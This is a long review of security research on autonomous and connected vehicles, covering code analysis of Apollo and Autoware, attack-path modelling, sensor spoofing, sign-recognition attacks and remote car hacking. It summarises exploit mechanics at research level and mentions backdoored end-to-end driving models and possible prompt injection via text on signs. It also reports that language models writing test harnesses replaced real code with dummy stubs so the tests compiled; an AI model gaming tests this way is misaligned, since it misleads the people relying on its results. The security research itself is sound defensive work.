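A position in a ROS 2 message may contain NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. Suppose a program calculates a steering angle from the car's reported position and then limits the angle to between −0.5 and 0.5, which would reduce an angle of 50 to 0.5. If the position is NaN, the angle is NaN too. The program tests whether the angle is greater than 0.5 and then whether it is less than −0.5. Both comparisons are false for NaN, so the program sends NaN to the steering.

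Six validity checks are few for a system of this size, but the count does not show how many are missing, since one check early in the stack can protect many later calculations. The method is also poorly suited to finding missing checks because it builds its list only from conditions already in the code.

To decide what to test, the August study gave every condition a score from 0 to 11. A condition earned three points for terms related to the car's movement, three for lying on one of the 482 paths, two for exposure to outside messages, two for checking a value and one for belonging to a safety-critical part of the stack. The study then tested the 740 conditions that scored at least five. These weights are as subjective as Howard's were for Windows.

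### Test programs that tested themselves

Haque's group then tried fuzzing, which means running code on many odd or malformed inputs to see whether it fails. Fuzzing one function inside Autoware requires a harness, a small test program that sets up everything the function needs. The group had two language models each write harnesses for all 740 conditions, with and without information from the static analysis, for a total of 2,960 harnesses.

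Only 701 of the harnesses compiled at the first attempt. Most of the others lacked necessary files or had the wrong paths to them. After the researchers fed back the compiler's error messages, all of one model's harnesses eventually compiled, but largely because the model had replaced the parts of Autoware that caused trouble with dummy code. 652 harnesses ran, for 60 seconds each instead of the planned 600, and 37 crashed, all in the dummy code. The tests confirmed no weakness in Autoware, but they ran very little of Autoware's code, so they are not evidence that it is secure.

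The follow-up had the same problem. It submitted 187 suspected weaknesses for testing, but 173 of the harnesses did not compile and the rest confirmed no weaknesses. It also used a better benchmark, 46 places in the code that Autoware's developers later repaired. Three established analysis tools, CodeQL, Semgrep and the Clang Static Analyzer, flagged none of them. A fourth, cppcheck, flagged one and raised 1,301 alerts in all. The best language model setup produced 351 findings, which came within ten lines of 35 of the 46 places. The same number of findings placed at random in the same code would come that close to about half as many.

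That is an advantage, but the hit rate is unlikely to be the same on a whole codebase, because the researchers chose 41 of the 161 functions the models examined for containing a known repair. A later repair also does not prove that the old code was a security risk.

### LAUFEN: starting from the accident

In *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology*, Dantas, Barner and colleagues (2022) started with the failures in Apollo that could hurt someone and worked backward to find how an attacker could cause them. Their tool, LAUFEN, needs three inputs.

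The researchers read through the code of Apollo 7.0, which has more than 500,000 lines of C++, and recorded which topics each component publishes and subscribes to. For example, one configuration file shows that planning subscribes to predictions, the car's position and the state of its chassis. The resulting model has 61 components with 341 ports, the points where data enters or leaves a component. The researchers then placed these components on a plan of the computers, gateways and network switches in a typical modern car, rather than any particular vehicle.

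The safety analysis identified four hazards and 21 loss scenarios, which describe how something going wrong could lead to a hazard. In one scenario, the planning function sends the control function a wrong trajectory, and the car brakes too gently to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. The planning and control functions, the trajectory message and the computer that runs both functions therefore need protection. The property to protect is integrity because the data is wrong. It would be availability if the message had failed to arrive.

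**The intruder.** An outside intruder starts at anything open to the world, such as a camera, Bluetooth or the T-Box, the unit that handles the car's outside communications. From there the intruder's reach spreads through the model by rules such as

$$\mathrm{reach}(p_1) \wedge \mathrm{writes}(p_1, p_2) \Rightarrow \mathrm{reach}(p_2)$$

An intruder who can reach port $p_1$ can also reach any port $p_2$ that $p_1$ writes to. An inside intruder can start at any component that publishes and can alter messages on any topic that lacks cryptographic protection.

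LAUFEN passes all this to DLV, a logic solver that works out what follows from a set of facts and rules. Listing every path through the model at once would take too long, so DLV first finds everything the intruder can reach and then searches only for paths to the items named in the loss scenarios. It found 152 paths for the outside intruder in 1.11 seconds and 94 for the inside intruder in 0.06 seconds.

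### A green light by radio

Eighteen of the outside paths run from the T-Box to the topic that reports the state of traffic lights. Apollo can get this state from its cameras or over V2X from equipment at the junction. In the model, both sources feed the same component, so Dantas and colleagues checked that component's code to see what happens when the sources conflict.

The component first sets the state of the light from the camera image, then overwrites that state if it has valid V2X data. If the camera image shows red and an attacker sends a well-formed message that reports green, planning receives green and the car may drive through a red light. The inside intruder can get the same result by altering the message between the component that receives V2X data and the one that handles traffic lights. The researchers knew of no earlier report of this attack.

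Dantas and colleagues did not carry out the attack on a car, and an operator could make it much harder by authenticating messages from junctions. But their finding is more specific than anything in the hand-drawn maps, which list V2X as an entry point without showing which source takes precedence when they conflict. They suggest adding a check that compares the two sources and, if they differ, alerts the driver or puts the car into a safe state. An attacker could then use false messages to stop cars at a junction, which is a nuisance but better than a collision.

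### Six places for 152 paths

An engineer cannot review 246 paths one by one, so Dantas's group looked for segments that paths share. All outside paths from a given starting point begin with the same few steps.

| Starting point | Paths | Where the shared stretch ends |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 27 | A network switch |
| Front left camera | 21 | Gateway 1 |
| Front right camera | 21 | Gateway 3 |
| Satellite receiver | 21 | Gateway 3 |
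| Front radar | 10 | The main driving computer |
| Rear radar | 10 | The main driving computer |
| Bluetooth | 21 | The cockpit computer |
| T-Box | 21 | Another network switch |

The 152 paths therefore pass through only six places. Protecting gateway 3 and the radars' connection to the driving computer would cover 62 of the paths. For the 94 inside paths, the group recommends that each publisher sign its messages, although signing slows the software somewhat.

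The reduction is less complete than it appears from the numbers. The firewalls the group proposes for these places can reject traffic from an unknown device. But neither firewalls nor message signing stops false signals sent to a sensor from outside the car, and 110 of the 152 paths start at a sensor. Signing messages on the inside paths also leaves a gap, because a program that an attacker has taken over can still sign its own messages.

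The loss scenarios also limit what LAUFEN covers. Theft of location data never appears because it does not cause a crash. A wrong route would probably count as a minor safety hazard, but Dantas and colleagues point out that an attacker could use one to abduct the passengers.

### What a scanner finds in driving code

Unlike LAUFEN, which finds routes through a design, *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for programming mistakes. The team ran 37 groups of CodeQL queries on 20 versions of Autoware, Apollo and AirSim and found 12 types of weakness. Integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its storage space and wraps round, made up 59.6% of the findings. Missing or faulty input checks made up 16.1%.

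An overflow in Autoware can let an invalid image region pass a bounds check. To make sure that a rectangular region does not extend past the right-hand edge of an image, the code adds the region's starting position to its width and compares the sum with the image width. If the numbers are stored in 32 bits, which can hold values up to 4,294,967,295, a larger sum wraps round. For example, if the image is 1,920 pixels wide, a region with a starting position of 100 and a stated width of 4,294,967,250 passes the check because the sum wraps round to 54. Subtracting the starting position from the image width and comparing the result with the region's width would avoid the overflow, provided the region starts inside the image.

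The percentages mostly reflect Apollo, because it had about 200 findings per version, compared with about ten in Autoware and eight in AirSim. The researchers also added up findings from all versions, so a mistake that appears in eight releases counts eight times. AirSim is an odd choice because it is a simulator, and its findings are mainly in code for communicating with drones.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that weaknesses cluster in modules related to perception. In the two Apollo versions they tested first, nearly half the findings in Apollo's own modules were in the sensor drivers, mostly in the code that processes lidar data. A positioning library called RTKLIB had almost as many findings as all those modules together, even though the researchers say they excluded third-party libraries from these figures. The drivers convert raw sensor data into a form that other programs can use,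 so the cluster is consistent with the idea that flaws are concentrated where outside data enters. But the researchers do not adjust for the amount of code in each module, and a large module will have more findings even if its quality is average.

Weaknesses usually stayed in the code for more than six months. Cheng's group reported six problems to developers, two in Autoware and four in Apollo. Autoware's developers fixed both within a month, and Cheng's group mentions no repair for the other four. The repairs show only that developers thought the code was worth correcting, although Cheng's group treats the response as proof that the weaknesses tangibly affect driving.

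*Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) used other scanners and reported different results for Apollo, Autoware Core (part of Autoware) and openpilot, a driver-assistance system for ordinary cars. Two scanners, Flawfinder and Bandit, together reported 1,489 problems in openpilot and 725 in Apollo. Semgrep reported more in Apollo's own code (71) than in openpilot's (57). The most common problem was poor handling of exceptional conditions, not integer overflow. The number of findings depends partly on the scanner, which makes it an unreliable way for a buyer to compare these systems.

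### Counting entry points among messages

The Manadhata-Wing metric counts methods, channels and stored data, and most of these have a counterpart in publish-subscribe software.

| In the metric | In driving software | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A function that runs when a message arrives | The sender is usually another program in the same car |
| Exit point | A function that publishes a message | It feeds other programs' entry points |
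| Channel | A topic | Several programs may publish on it |
| Untrusted data | A map, configuration file or parameter | Very little |
| Privilege | What the message can make the car do | The program's user account does not reveal it |
| Access rights | Permission to publish on the topic | ROS 2 requires none by default |

Untrusted data is the part of the metric that applies best to driving software. In one of the weaknesses that Cheng's group found in Apollo, data from an environment variable reaches a command that deletes files. The metric already covers environment variables.

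Manadhata's group found entry points by searching for calls to functions such as *read*, but this is harder in ROS 2, where the framework reads the data and passes the message to the program. For this reason, CodeQL queries in the *LLMSec-AV* experiments could not follow data from an incoming message into the function that handles it, and they returned nothing until the researchers configured CodeQL to treat each field of the message as outside data. The number of entry points is also uncertain. The August study counts 248 subscriptions in Autoware, while the September one mentions more than 1,200 functions that handle them, and neither explains the difference.

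The ratio of damage to effort becomes much less informative. If anyone on the network can publish on any topic, every topic takes the same effort to attack. If the music player and the planner run under the same user account, the metric also assigns them the same potential for damage. An analyst would have to take the damage values from a safety analysis, as LAUFEN does when it picks out the trajectory message. The metric could then show the benefit of signing a topic, since signing raises the attacker's effort.

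A sum over entry points would still miss how an error spreads from one module to the next, which LAUFEN's paths represent.

### From public code to a car on the road

Waymo, Tesla and most other companies keep their driving software private, so none of these studies could examine it. Apollo is probably the closest substitute, since developers have used it for self-driving taxis and buses. A company that builds on open code may sign the messages on its topics, remove programs it does not need or put the driving computer behind a gateway, and each of these changes would close attack paths that exist in the public version. The company may also add its own code, with entry points that outsiders cannot list.

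Even in the public version, an attack path found by analyzing the code may not work. Another program may reject the false value first, or the code may run only in a configuration that nobody uses. For instance, a car without a remote emergency stop may not need the heartbeat topic. Haque's group recommends sending hostile messages to a complete running copy of the software instead of testing functions one at a time, which would also avoid the dummy code. A company could run this test on the exact software and hardware in its cars.

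## Experiments on sensors: which attacks reach the vehicle's behaviour

Firewalls and message signatures do not stop false signals that reach a sensor from outside the car. Researchers have misled every common type of vehicle sensor, but far fewer have checked whether this changes how the car drives.

### Misleading each sensor

A camera records any light that reaches it, so an attacker can change either the scene or the light. Researchers have put stickers on signs and vehicles, projected patterns onto roads and aimed lasers or infrared light at the lens. A sticker's appearance changes with distance, angle and lighting as the car approaches, so its designer optimises the pattern over many simulated views at once, a method called expectation over transformation.

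A lidar measures distance by timing a laser pulse's round trip. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a false echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds before the true one makes an object appear 15 metres too close. False echoes can create a phantom vehicle, and strong ones can drown out the echoes from a real vehicle. Radar has the same two weaknesses, because an attacker can imitate its radio waveform or jam it. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues also describe passive tags that create or hide objects on radar.

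A satellite receiver calculates its position from the timing of signals. In a "carry-off" attack, forged signals first match the real ones, then gradually overpower them and shift the reported position away from the true one. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation with tiny moving parts, and sound at the right frequency can make these parts vibrate as if the car were moving. An uncorrected false acceleration of only 0.1 metres per second squared puts the estimated position five metres off after ten seconds. The sound source has to be close to the sensor and well aligned with it, which makes this attack difficult on a road.

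Sound can also disturb a camera's stabiliser and blur the picture. Zhu and other researchers combined this with a sticker that had no effect on its own, so the attacker could choose when the sticker worked.

An attacker can often produce the same false reading in several ways. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that a laser, a specially shaped object and a carefully placed ordinary object can all give a lidar the same false points. A defence that recognises foreign laser pulses would not stop an attacker who uses an object such as a piece of cardboard.

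### What an error needs to get through

Zhang's group drew a graph for each attack to follow its effects through the car. The nodes are physical attacks, errors in a component, and consequences such as braking or a collision. Each arrow has a condition that must hold for the effect to reach the next node. An arrow can start from several nodes because fusion combines data from several sensors.

The group describes each error by six attributes. Precision is how closely the attacker controls the error, continuity is how consistently it lasts from frame to frame, and intensity is how far it exceeds ordinary faults. The other three are the error's distance from the car, whether the car is moving, and whether the error changes over time. The table gives the main conditions, with an example of what can stop an error at each stage.

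| Stage | What the error needs | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | More influence than the other sensors' readings | The camera shows an empty road |
| Tracking | Movement or change, over several frames | The error lasts for one frame |
| Prediction | Movement or change, in practically every frame | The software does not predict slow objects |
| Planning | For many errors, a particular scene | The car misses a stop sign where no stop is needed |
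| Braking or collision | A position close to a moving car | The phantom is too far away |

The lidar phantom described at the start of this report shows how the conditions combine. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second, and an attacker makes the car's lidar report a vehicle 15 metres ahead and 1.5 metres outside the lane. The phantom moves forwards at 4 metres per second and drifts towards the lane at 1 metre per second, but it appears in only 80% of frames.

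1. **Fusion.** The camera shows nothing there, so the error continues only if the software gives the lidar more weight.
2. **Tracking.** The software joins the detections into one track and fills the gaps. An error that succeeds in under 90% of frames has at most medium continuity, but tracking can raise this to high.
3. **Prediction.** The software extends the drift. In 1.5 seconds the phantom will enter the lane, just as the car, closing at 10 metres per second, reaches it.
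4. **Planning.** To stay five metres behind, the car must lose 10 metres per second while it closes the gap by ten metres. That takes a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared.
5. **Control.** The car brakes hard.

Without the prediction step, a phantom at 15 metres would have been too far away to cause hard braking. Zhang and colleagues think existing lidar attacks could take this route, but write that it is unclear how reliable such attacks are outside simulation.

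### A stop sign the car had already recorded

Tracking can also keep an error from affecting how the vehicle drives. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, tested three published ways of hiding a stop sign with stickers or altered posters. They simulated each one under 45 combinations of speed, light and weather, using software that included tracking, planning and control.

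All three attacks fooled the detector. The most successful, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90% of frames over the last ten metres. But it made the car cross the stop line only at 10 miles per hour, the lowest speed tested, and the other two attacks never did. The car had detected the sign from farther away and started tracking it. The track was still active when the detections stopped, so the planner did not cancel the stop.

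The low speed helped ShapeShifter because the sign stayed hidden for longer. A car takes 2.2 seconds to cover ten metres at a steady 10 miles per hour, and 0.9 seconds at 25. If the software deletes a track after two seconds without a detection, only the slower car loses track of the sign.

Shen and colleagues cite an estimate by Jia and other researchers that an attack on camera detection alone could succeed in up to 98% of frames without affecting tracking. Suppose a tracker deletes an object only after missing it in 60 frames in a row. If the attack's success in each frame is independent of the others, an attack that succeeds 98% of the time has about a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) of hiding the object throughout a given run of 60 frames.

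Most researchers had not tested whether attacks affect the vehicle's behaviour. Shen's group reviewed 53 papers, covering 54 attacks and nine defences. Only 16 of these 63 entries (25.4%) tested the whole vehicle's behaviour, and the share was 7.4% for camera object detection, the most studied component. In a review of drone security, every attack study tested the whole system. None of the driving papers attacked prediction or planning, but by 2025 Zhang's group listed several that did, including attacks in which another driver follows a path chosen to mislead the car's predictions.

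### Eight findings about feasibility

Zhang and colleagues drew eight findings from their graphs.

1. Sensor fusion is a serious obstacle to attacks on one sensor, but researchers had tested only four of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against it.
2. Attackers lose precision outdoors and rarely know the car's exact equipment. One satellite-spoofing attack, for example, assumes that the attacker has the victim's lidar image.
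3. Some attacks have to continue over many frames. Sustaining a prediction error for six frames proved much harder than causing it in one.
4. An error usually has to appear close to the car, where it is hardest to create. An attack that hid objects from a lidar worked at five metres on some equipment, but became less effective at shorter distances.
5. A chain of published models is a poor substitute for real driving software. Apollo uses its neural predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. It may also skip prediction for slow objects, which would defeat an attack that makes a parked car appear to move.
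6. Indirect errors, such as a missed sign or a late detection, cause harm only in particular scenes.
7. Tracking and prediction can make a small detection error worse, as with the lidar phantom.
8. An error in the car's own position spreads widely, because detection, prediction and planning all use that position.

Two attacks can therefore enter through the same lidar, but one may stop at sensor fusion while the other reaches the brakes. The graphs are less useful for estimating how often either outcome would happen, because they grade errors only roughly and researchers built them from papers. Fifteen specialists checked the graphs against papers they had written or knew well, but did not check them against cars. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every aspect of correctness, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty.

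### Twelve attacks that few had tried

The graphs also contain routes that researchers have neglected. Zhang and colleagues propose twelve.

| Proposed attack | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| Make the software keep changing an object's type | Tracking discards the object's history |
| Delay the camera or lidar data | Fusion combines views from different moments |
| Shift the car's estimated position | Prediction misjudges other vehicles' paths |
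| Use false lidar points to disturb tracking | The car follows a false track |
| Use false lidar points to change an object's type | The car responds as if to a different kind of object |
| Place an object that camera and lidar both misclassify | The same, despite fusion |
| Attack detection, tracking and prediction together | A small error grows at each stage |
| Blur the camera with sound or electromagnetic signals | Tracking loses objects or confuses them |
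| Coordinate attacks on camera and lidar | The sensors confirm each other's errors |
| Coordinate attacks on satellite and inertial sensors | The same, for the car's position |
| Combine false objects with a weakness in planning | Phantoms beside the road stop the car |
| Use different attacks one after another | The car stays stuck at a junction |

The last four rows describe clusters of attacks, so twelve is not a count of separate routes.

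The group tried the first three on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. In the first, they switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker deleted that car's track and started a new one, which was too short for prediction to use. In the second, they delayed the lidar data by one second, and the fused result missed a vehicle ten metres ahead. If a car is moving at 14 metres per second, data that is one second old shows a stationary obstacle ahead 14 metres farther away than it is. In the third, they shifted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre, and the software predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

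In each experiment, the researchers put an error directly into recorded data. They did not test whether an attacker could cause that error with a laser or by fooling a receiver, or whether the vehicle would react, for example by braking. The results therefore support only the steps between the first and last of each attack route.

### Hidden signs and cars on sale

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested commercial cars instead of research models. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from them. One car recognised both signs and the other three recognised one each, which gave five recognition functions to attack. The group designed each of three published attacks with two publicly available machine learning models, making 30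 combinations of function, attack and model. They ran each combination three times.

Two of the 30 combinations worked, each in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when researchers transferred the attacks to unfamiliar models. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car, which still recognised every altered speed limit sign.

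An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported consistent success against a commercial system under real driving conditions. Wang's result does not contradict it, because an attack that is completely reliable on one product may not work at all on another.

The group then investigated why the success rate was low. They showed a sign to each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. These cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass its location, whereas ordinary tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds.

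Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to add a fake one. Suppose the car can store a sign after seeing it for $t$ seconds, travels at speed $v$ and can detect the sign from distance $d$. It then has $m = d/(vt)$ chances to store the sign. If an attack succeeds at each chance with probability $f$, the probabilities of overall success are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = f^{m} \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-f)^{m}$$

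With $f = 0.5$ and five chances, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%. Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of the formula to the published attacks. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, one hiding attack's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and another's from 87.1% to 45.1%. For attacks transferred to unfamiliar models, one method scored 12.4% at hiding a stop sign and 64.2% at creating one. The formula treats each chance as independent, which probably makes hiding look harder than it is, since a sticker that works at 20 metres may well work at 15.

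But memory cannot fully explain the results on the road. The attacks fooled only one car, and that car stores signs. The one car without such a memory resisted all six attacks on it.

The test speed also affects the result. The group drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, starting about 50 metres from the sign. If the car needs one second to store a sign, it has about 22 chances at that speed but fewer than four at 30 miles per hour. An attack that blocks each chance 90% of the time would hide the sign in 9% of slow approaches and 68% of fast ones. In Shen's simulation, slow driving instead helped the attack because it gave the track time to expire. Whether a slow test understates or overstates the danger therefore depends on the design of the car's memory.

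Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure uses the total sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four and do not say which four. If the untested brand was Toyota, the same calculation without its sales gives about 19%. They also judged an attack's success by what the car displayed to the driver, so the tests do not show whether any car would have braked or driven on.

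### Newer lidars

In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), researchers could reliably add at most 200 false points to the output of a Velodyne VLP-16 lidar. Later equipment could add thousands, according to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of lidar attacks.

Takami Sato and other researchers published a study of newer lidars in 2024. These devices vary the timing of their pulses, so an attacker cannot easily predict when a false echo should arrive. Some also fingerprint their pulses, which helps the receiver reject foreign ones. *Navigating Threats* reports that these features make it harder to inject a chosen pattern of points, such as the outline of a car. But the 2024 study also presented a way to remove real objects without synchronising with the lidar. The newer hardware therefore protects better against false objects than against the removal of real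 vehicles, which is usually more dangerous.

High-frequency jamming may not require precise timing. The attacker sends pulses much faster than the lidar does, so nearly every measurement picks up several false echoes and the point cloud turns into noise. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) cites earlier evidence that existing protections may still leave the car unable to detect pedestrians. The paper argues that little can be recovered from the finished point cloud, and instead tries to reconstruct the scene from the full light signal the sensor receives.

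Other attacks target localisation. Many robots and vehicles estimate their movement by matching each lidar scan with earlier ones, a method called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). False points usually have little effect in a city street or a building, because there are many real walls and corners to match. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) changed the shape and timing of the false points so that they misled the matching even in these places. They also built a defence that compares the lidar estimate with movement estimated from inertial sensors, and report that it detects the attack and reduces the error in position. To defeat this defence, an attacker would also have to mislead the inertial sensors, which would probably mean getting much closer to the car.

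### Fusion as a defence and a target

McGraw and colleagues recommended combining different kinds of sensor, known as sensor fusion, as a defence. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and found that only a few examined fusion. They treat fusion itself as a target, because the software needs some rule for reconciling sensors that disagree, and an attacker can exploit that rule.

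In early fusion, the software combines camera and lidar data before it looks for objects. A network trained on the combined data can learn to use one sensor's data to interpret the other's, but it is hard to tell how much weight it gives to each. In late fusion, the software finds objects separately in each sensor's data, then matches them. A common test projects the lidar's box onto the camera image and divides the area where it overlaps the camera's box by the total area the two boxes cover. The software accepts the match if the result exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5.

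Suppose a real car is 40 metres ahead and an attacker makes the lidar report it at 30 metres. At 30 metres the car should look a third wider and taller in the camera image. If the lidar and camera boxes have the same centre, their overlap is (30/40)² = 0.56. Software that requires an overlap of at least 0.5 accepts this match and may use the wrong distance. At 25 metres the overlap would be 0.39 and the match would fail. Fusion limits the attacker to an error of about 12 metres in this example, but within that limit the software accepts the false lidar reading as consistent with the camera. Hallyburton and other researchers used this kind of geometry in their "frustum" attack, which manipulates only the lidar and stays consistent with the camera.

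Other attacks mislead several sensors at once. Cao et al. designed a physical object that both camera and lidar fail to detect, and Zhu et al. extended the idea to radar. Junjie Shen et al. attacked localisation. They waited until the satellite position had more influence than the other sensors, then used small false offsets to push the estimated position off the road.

Khan's group also simulated a new attack that combines infrared light on the camera with false lidar points to create a phantom object in both sensors' data. The simulation was digital. On a road, the attacker would have to keep both signals aimed at a moving car and make the two phantoms overlap in every frame. The group describes the result as proof of a practical threat, but it is better evidence that fusion software would accept matching errors from the two sensors than that anyone could produce them.

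A defender should therefore test fusion with errors in two sensors at once, not just with one sensor missing. Fusion is easy to leave off a list of places to protect because no outsider touches it directly, which means it is not an entry point.

### When the modules disappear

Tracking compensated for the hidden stop sign because the software stored objects as separate tracks. An end-to-end driving model, in which a single network does the work of several modules, may have no such tracks, so Zhang's conditions for an attack to pass each module may not apply.

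Four of the 54 attacks in Shen's review targeted end-to-end models. In one, Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor during training and triggered it with a picture on a roadside billboard. The entry points were the training data and the camera, as they might be in a modular car, but an analyst could not tell whether the billboard had produced a false object, a false lane or an error of another kind. The Off-Track Attack on federated driving models presents the same problem, because the first visible sign of the error is the wrong path.

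Some of Zhang's attributes still apply to end-to-end models. A tester can measure how far the path moves, how many frames the change lasts and how close to the car it begins. Defences are harder to place than in a modular car, where engineers can add a check between prediction and planning. With an end-to-end model, they may have to compare the final path with a separate safety system.

Vision-language driving models also process text, which may give attackers another route. If such a model treats writing on a sign as an instruction, an attacker could use words instead of an optimised sticker. This would resemble the indirect prompt injection that Vassilev and colleagues describe for web pages. Testers would then need to try readable messages as well as strange patterns, and check whether they change the car's path or only the model's description of the scene.

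### Laboratory, simulator and road

A laboratory is the best place to test whether a false signal gets into a sensor, because researchers can control the distance, aim and lighting, and count how many false points a lidar registers. These tests usually cannot show whether a car would brake. Tests on recorded drives run the car's software on realistic scenes, but the software's decisions do not change what happens next in the recording.

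In a simulator, the car's decisions change what happens next. Researchers can also repeat an attack at many speeds and in different weather without endangering anyone or buying a research vehicle, which Shen and colleagues put at $250,000. Shen and colleagues checked their simulator by comparing its stop sign detections with those from 20 real drives under the same attack. The average correlation was 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is good support for simulating stickers on stop signs, but it does not show that the simulator reproduces laser pulses or radio interference accurately, because those depend on the physics of each sensor.

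Tests with real cars include everything the manufacturer has added, such as the sign memory that Wang's group discovered. The researchers can see the display or feel the brakes, but they have to infer the cause. They can also do far fewer runs. An attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row, so three failures do not rule it out. Ruling out a 50% success rate with 95% confidence takes five failures in a row, and ruling out a 5% rate takes 59.

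## Attacks on production vehicles: which entry points were used

An attacker can operate a car's brakes without fooling its sensors. In 2010, researchers at two American universities showed that anyone connected to a car's internal network could interfere with its brakes and engine. Critics replied that an attacker with that access could cut the brake lines instead. The following year, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues answered this objection in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* by breaking into the same kind of network without touching the car.

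The test car was a moderately priced saloon with fewer than 30 small computers on board. Its manufacturer built between 100,000 and 200,000 of that model in a year.

### Three kinds of access

Checkoway's group sorted the entry points by what an attacker needs to deliver malicious input. Indirect physical access relies on someone else connecting the attacker's material to the car, for instance by playing a CD. Short-range wireless access requires a transmitter within 5 to 300 metres of the car, depending on the channel. Long-range access works from more than a kilometre away, through broadcasts such as satellite radio or a mobile connection to a specific car.

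| Access | What the researchers did | What the user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect physical | Replaced the media player's software from a CD | A cryptic message on the display |
| Indirect physical | Hid an attack in a song file on a CD | A CD that seems to malfunction |
| Indirect physical | Took over the device that mechanics plug into the car | Nothing |
| Short-range | Attacked over Bluetooth from an app on the driver's phone | Nothing |
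| Short-range | Guessed the Bluetooth PIN and connected a laptop | Nothing |
| Long-range | Telephoned the car | Nothing |

Each of these entry points gave the researchers control of the whole car. The media player could send messages on one internal network, and from there the researchers could reprogram the computers that link that network to the others. They had assumed that carmakers separated the networks for security, but people in the industry told them that the usual reasons were bandwidth and ease of integration.

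The mechanics' device let attackers reach the most cars with the least work. It accepted commands over the workshop's Wi-Fi without a password, and errors in its setup program let the researchers run their own code on it. They wrote a worm that spread from one device to the next. An infected device could plant software in every car it was connected to, and that software could be set to activate on a chosen date.

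Guessing the Bluetooth PIN took longer. The car answered pairing requests even when nobody had put it into pairing mode, and a laptop could try eight or nine PINs a minute. At that rate, an average of about ten hours to find the PIN implies roughly 10,000 possible PINs. In three trials the researchers needed 13.5, 12.5 and 0.25 hours. They point out that an attacker trying a thousand cars at once could expect to get into at least one within a minute. At 8.5 guesses per car, the chance is about 57%.

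The telephone attack combined several errors in the telematics unit, the computer that connects the car to the mobile network.

1. The unit receives data as sound over an ordinary voice call. Its modem software accepts packets of up to 1,024 bytes, but the program that receives them assumes about 100, so a longer packet can overwrite the program's memory.
2. The attack needs more than 300 bytes. At about 21 bytes per second that takes over 14 seconds, and the car hangs up after 12 unless the caller has proved its identity.
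3. The car tests callers with a random number. For about one number in 256, it accepts a wrong answer in the right format, so the attacker keeps calling until one of these comes up.
4. The attacker then raises the time limit to 60 seconds, calls again and sends the attack.

Checkoway and colleagues give an average of 128 calls, but if each call had an independent one-in-256 chance of success, the average would be 256. They carried out the final step by playing an audio file from an iPod into an office phone.

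In later tests, two cars more than 1,000 miles apart sounded a chime in response to a single command. The researchers also recorded conversations in the cabin and sent them over the internet. In a simulated theft, they made the car unlock its doors and start its engine so that an accomplice could drive it. The accomplice could only drive it back and forth because the researchers did not want to break the steering lock.

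They ruled out satellite positioning as a practical entry point because cars process its signals mostly in dedicated hardware, which leaves little software to exploit. That reasoning covers attackers who want to run code, but not those who only want to mislead the car about its position. Such an attack matters much more in a car that drives itself.

### Flaws between suppliers

Checkoway and colleagues noticed that nearly all the vulnerabilities were where code from one organisation met code from another. One flaw was in the code that connected the modem software to the rest of the telematics unit. The programmers who wrote this connecting code had assumed shorter packets. The researchers found no flaw in the modem software itself, which came from a supplier called Airbiquity. The Bluetooth flaw was in similar connecting code. The CD update function seems to have been a leftover in the media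 player supplier's code that the carmaker did not know about.

The way carmakers buy software plausibly explains this pattern. They send a specification to a supplier, as they do for mechanical parts, and often never see the source code. Each supplier tests its own component, but an assumption missing from the specification may go unchecked until somebody attacks the finished car.

"Virtually all" refers to only a handful of flaws in one car model, and some of them fit the pattern poorly. The paper does not trace the song-file flaw to a boundary between suppliers, and the mistake in checking callers' answers was a logic error. Still, the finding shows a weakness in lists that give each component its own row. An engineer could review and approve the Bluetooth library and the telematics unit separately without examining the code that joins them.

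### A ranking from repair manuals

Security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek wanted to know whether other cars were equally exposed. Buying and dismantling dozens of cars would have cost too much, so they used technical documents to compare 21 models in *A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Valasek and Miller, 2014). Valasek stressed in *Remote survey paper (car hacking)* (Valasek, 2014) that they had not physically looked at the cars and had worked from manufacturers' websites for mechanics.

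They divided an attack into three stages: getting into a computer that receives outside signals, passing messages from there to a computer that controls something physical, and making that second computer do something dangerous. They rated 20 of the cars on each stage. The table shows seven of those cars, and more plus signs mean an easier target.

| Car | Attack surface | Network layout | Computer-controlled driving features | Place in the survey |
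|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 Jeep Cherokee | ++ | ++ | ++ | Most hackable |
| 2015 Cadillac Escalade | ++ | + | + | Second most |
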